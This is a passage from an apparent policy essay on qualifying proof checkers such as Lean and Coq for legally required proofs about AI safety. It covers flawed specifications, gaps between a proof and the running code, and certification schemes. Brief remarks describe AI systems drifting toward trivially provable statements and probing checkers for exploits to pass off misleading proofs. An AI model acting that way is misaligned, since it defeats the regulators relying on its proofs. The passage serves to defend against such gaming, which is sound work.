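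The draft does not cover whether the statement matches what the regulator meant, whether the formal model fits the real machine, or whether the software around the verified part works. DO-330 requires someone to validate a tool's operational requirements, but only once for each use of the tool, whereas every new AI system would come with a new statement and a new model.

### A true theorem about an unsafe tank

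Suppose the pressure in a tank must never exceed 100 bar. The engineers define the safety margin as 100 − *p*, where *p* is the pressure in whole bars, and require that it never be negative:

100 − *p* ≥ 0

An AI system translates this into Lean and represents pressure with the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), since pressure is never below zero. But in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 100 − 130 is 0. The margin therefore cannot be negative at any pressure, and a one-line proof shows that the theorem is true of every controller, including one that takes the tank to 130 bar.

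A sound checker must accept that proof. The statement would have worked if the AI system had written *p* ≤ 100 or used integers, which can be negative.

Running more checkers would not help. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used the same kind of subtraction to "prove" a version of Goldbach's conjecture, the open claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The statement required two odd primes whose sum minus *n* is zero, rather than two that add up to *n*. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy this for every even *n* from 6 upwards, since 6 − 20, for example, counts as 0. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers in ordinary arithmetic, and 3 + 3 equalled only one of them, 6.

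Trying actual values would expose both errors. For the tank, somebody could set *p* to 130 and check that the requirement fails. Before accepting proofs of any specification, a regulator could test it this way on a few machines known to be unsafe. Such tests take little effort, but they find only the mistakes that somebody thinks to look for.

### Statements in AI-written proofs

The Xena Project recommends asking four questions about any Lean code, especially if AI wrote it. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? A qualified checker is meant to settle all of these except whether the statements match.

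In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with such code, the Xena Project found around 38 for which the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and the Xena Project had no reason to expect the remaining papers to fail its tests. (A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.) Readers may still assume more than the developer has claimed. A regulator who supplies the statement to be proved avoids this problem.

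Someone still has to read the statement, which can be a large job. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The definitions that give the theorem's statement its meaning are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The Xena Project's blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of them, and considered the existence of the proof "by far the strongest evidence" that the statement was right.

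That is reasonable for a theorem mathematicians already believe, because many mistakes in the definitions would make it false and therefore impossible to prove. The evidence is much weaker for a safety property, because a mistake can make the theorem easier to prove, as the one about the tank did. An AI system that is allowed to propose its own statements and is rewarded for proving them could drift towards such mistakes.

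*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) found overstated results in a collaborative search for faster ways to multiply whole numbers. Five of the search's ten parts were labelled "Proved", but only three of those established the full claim. The other two covered only special cases with fixed constants. At Artificial Wasteland, the website with 26 published Lean files, 13 descriptions claimed more than the files proved. The AI agents reviewing the site listed another 20 discrepancies for later correction. In most of these, the file proved something about its own definition, while the website described the real thing the definition stood for.

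Mickus and Petkevičius therefore give each claim two grades, one for how complete the proof is and one for how faithfully the statement captures the original claim. Once the proof is complete, people need to audit only the statement and the definitions it depends on. They can ignore the intermediate results, because an odd or trivial lemma cannot make a correctly stated theorem false. So the audit may be manageable even for a proof of 13 million lines.

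AI can do some of the auditing. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a study, LeanTrail, in which 17.9 per cent of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash passed as faithful were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol never passed a weakened statement, but it recognised only 52.4 per cent of the items that people had counted as formalised. A cautious model like GPT-6 Sol would suit a regulator better, since its errors only give people more to read.

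### When the written argument differs from the formal one

A formal proof can also establish the right theorem by a different argument from the one people have read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is at least zero whenever *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When the chatbot was asked to put this proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user might easily have concluded that Lean had confirmed the original argument.

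Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. In one place the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. The Lean code establishes the main theorem, as they accept, but not every step of the paper.

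A regulator can often ignore such differences, because any valid proof of the right statement is enough. The differences matter if other engineers rely on a step in the written version. Suppose the developer's report argues that the tank stays below 80 bar during start-up, and someone chooses a cheaper pipe on that basis. If the formal proof takes another route to the 100-bar limit, nobody has checked the claim about 80 bar. The regulator should require a separate formal statement for every claim that other engineers rely on.

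Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can reliably resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, a task they rank as harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result concerns all possible texts, so it does not prevent people from agreeing on what one short specification means. But it means a regulator cannot expect to buy a qualified tool that turns every English safety rule into the right formal statement.

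### From the proof to the running machine

Even a correct statement may be about a model instead of the program that will run. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) uses Aeneas, the tool that Breitner used for con-ron, to translate Rust programs into Lean, and the proofs are about the translation. The researchers run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results for evidence that they behave alike. The kernel's verdict covers the Lean version completely, but the link to the Rust version depends on these tests.

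A checked proof gives even less assurance about the physical world. A proof about the tank might assume that the pressure rises by at most 2 bar a second and that the sensor never sticks. Engineers have to support these assumptions with measurements and maintenance records, which a proof checker never receives.

The remaining gap is the software underneath the verified program. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that trusting a proof requires trusting only the kernel that checks it, while running a compiled program requires trusting more than that. For example, ten AI agents wrote a file compression program called lean-zip and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original.

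*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip in April 2026. An agent running Claude tried more than 105 million inputs over a weekend. It found no memory faults in the verified code but found two problems outside it.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archives, which nobody had proved anything about. This code used the size recorded in the archive's index without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

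The other was in Lean's runtime, which reserved 24 + *n* bytes of memory to store *n* bytes. A 64-bit integer goes back to zero after 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, so if *n* is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. The program then tried to read far more data into them, which could overwrite other parts of memory. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then.

A regulator who approved lean-zip because of its theorem would have approved a program that a tiny file could crash. Qualifying the checker more strictly would not have helped, because the theorem was true. People had to notice that the theorem did not cover the archive reader and test the compiled program.

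### Conditions of use

Vendors of certified tools often supply a safety manual, which tells users how they must use the tool for the certificate to apply. AI Online describes an early example, the code analyser QA-C, which its maker sold with a safety manual. IEC 61508 requires something similar for every T2 tool. A regulator writing such a manual for a proof checker could take most of it from two existing documents.

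One is The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, which separates honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from malicious ones, whose authors try to mislead. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious group. It then describes four checks, each stronger than the one before:

| Check | What it adds | What users must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of the statement | The authors of imported libraries, including any axioms they added |
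| A list of the axioms used | Exposes unfinished proofs and extra axioms | The honesty of those authors |
| Running the stored proofs through the kernel again | Catches most attempts to bypass the kernel | That nobody has compromised the computer or changed how Lean reads the statement |
| comparator with an external checker | Protects against deliberately malicious proofs | Lean's logic, comparator, its sandbox, the trusted statement, and that no fault affects all the checkers at once |

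Only comparator is suitable for a law about powerful AI. Even with comparator, The Lean Language Reference advises anyone unsure what a theorem means to examine its statement and all the definitions it depends on, paying particular attention to custom notation.

The other document, *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021), comes from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the research institute Inria. It applies when a company submits Coq proofs as part of a Common Criteria security evaluation. ANSSI lists seven assurance levels for these evaluations, and the highest requires a formally verified design. The document has 27 rules for developers and seven for evaluators, who must also confirm that the developers have followed theirs.

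Some of the rules protect the logic. Developers must name the version of Coq they used, avoid options that weaken its checks, and finish every proof. They may use only the logical axioms in certain parts of the standard library, and must list them. Evaluators look up the version's known critical bugs and run a separate program, coqchk, on all the compiled files.

Other rules are about meaning, such as the requirement that developers describe at least one situation, however trivial, in which all their assumptions hold. This shows that the assumptions do not contradict each other. If someone assumed both that the tank's relief valve always opens above 90 bar and that it once stayed shut at 95 bar, they could prove any claim about the tank.

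Developers must also show that the objects they define can exist, or justify at length why they have not shown this. ANSSI and INRIA give the example of defining trees so that every tree contains two smaller trees. No tree can be the smallest, so no trees exist, and any claim about "every tree" is trivially true. A safety property about every sequence of commands would be trivially true in the same way if a similar mistake meant that no sequence could exist.

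Several more rules make statements easier to read. For instance, developers must add brackets to their main theorems where the order of operations could be unclear, and evaluators must display type conversions that Coq normally hides. But none of the rules is aimed at the mistake about the tank, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero in Coq too.

ANSSI and Inria impose these rules on the people whose proofs are under evaluation and have someone else do the checking, whereas an ordinary safety manual is for engineers who want the right answer from their own tool. A proof law would need the same division between the people it binds and the people who check.

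It would also need to be stricter about known bugs. Evaluators may accept a version of Coq with a known critical bug if the proof does not use the affected features. A regulator should insist on a repaired version when the proofs come from an AI system that may be looking for faults in the checker.

Individual projects can also set conditions. NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy*, for a project called L4YAML, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, forbids unfinished proofs, and requires a proof that every function eventually stops. According to the policy, "if the kernel accepts the proofs, the properties hold". That is fair for the Lean source code, but not necessarily for the compiled program.

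### Who accepts the evidence

In aviation, the authority accepts the evidence for a tool as part of a particular certification project. Under EASA's rules, the applicant submits certain tool qualification documents with its software documents and must produce any other tool data on request. The authority can therefore judge the tool and its use together.

Under IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, a testing body may certify a tool for many users at once. TÜV NORD (2025) certified the debugger winIDEA for use up to ASIL D and TCL3 under ISO 26262, and up to SIL 3 under IEC 61508. The certificate names the exact version of the support package behind the qualification. Formal verification tools can also get such certificates. *Tool Qualification for Functional Safety Standards*, from the chip verification toolmaker OneSpin, describes OneSpin's own certification by TÜV SÜD.

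According to TÜV NORD's *Trusted Tool*, each project that uses a certified tool must still analyse how much trust it places in the tool and whether anyone would notice a failure. Instead of relying on a certificate, a company can do the qualification itself and keep the evidence for its own assessors.

A legal proof requirement would need something different from each of these:

| Who approves | What the approval covers | What a proof law would have to add |
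|---|---|---|
| A public authority | One tool in one project | Specialists who can judge proof checkers, and a legal right to the checker's records |
| A testing body | One tool for many users | A standard written for proof checkers, and rules on who may test against it |
| The company | One tool in the company's own work | Independent review, and access for the regulator to every proof and setting |

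A certificate under the existing clauses would not be enough. Clause 7.4.4 of IEC 61508 requires little evidence about a T2 tool, and a proof checker could meet it without anyone having tried to make it accept a false claim. The new standard would have to include requirements like the six above, as well as a search for exploits.

Approval by the developer is the weakest choice, because the developer benefits when the checker accepts a proof. Proofs partly remedy this, because the regulator can run its own copy of the checker on the same files and ignore the developer's result.

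### One approval for everyone

A regulator could instead approve a checker once and let every developer rely on it. This makes more sense for a proof checker than for most tools. A compiler has many settings, so it behaves differently in each project, but a proof checker always does the same task, which is to check whether a proof is valid. If the regulator runs the checker on the regulator's own computers, the environment is always the same too.

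A single approval would also save work. According to eeNews Europe's *Tasking’s VX-Toolset sees TÜV safety certifications*, one benefit of certified compilers is that designers need not acquire special skills to qualify them. A small AI company is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge whether a checker's kernel is sound. Also, if each developer could choose and qualify its own checker, some would look for the one most likely to accept their proofs.

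The main argument against a general approval is that everyone would depend on the same checker. A single fault could let through invalid proofs from every company, and every company's models could learn to exploit the same program. Requiring proofs to pass two approved checkers from separate developers would reduce this risk, except where the checkers share a fault.

A general approval could also stay in force after its evidence had gone out of date. eeNews Europe's *Safety-critical ISO26262 ASIL D certification for static analysis tool* describes a certificate that covers the analyser Axivion Suite from release 7.1 onwards. Open-ended approval is convenient for an analyser that companies use on their own code, but for a proof checker it could cover a new release before anyone had tried to break that release. The approval should name exact versions, and the regulator must be able to withdraw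 it within hours.

Another objection is that some uses are too dangerous for a general certificate. Embedded Computing Design's *Beyond TÜV* accepts that certified tools are sufficient in many cases, but argues that a growing number of very high-stakes applications need more, and recommends qualification under ISO 26262 or DO-330. A regulator could answer this objection by approving the checker for the most dangerous use from the start, because the evidence would then be strong enough for every less dangerous use.

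The most serious problem is that people may read "approved checker" as "approved system". A general approval should therefore cover only the six requirements, and a named official should separately sign off the statement, the model and the surrounding software for each AI system. DO-330 already splits the work on bought-in tools similarly between vendor and customer. Another precedent comes from France, where the national certification body keeps a record of outside Coq libraries that developers may use, sometimes with restrictions. ANSSI and INRIA explain that if evaluators review a whole library, later evaluations can reuse the result, but if they review only the parts one project needs, the next project may have to start again.
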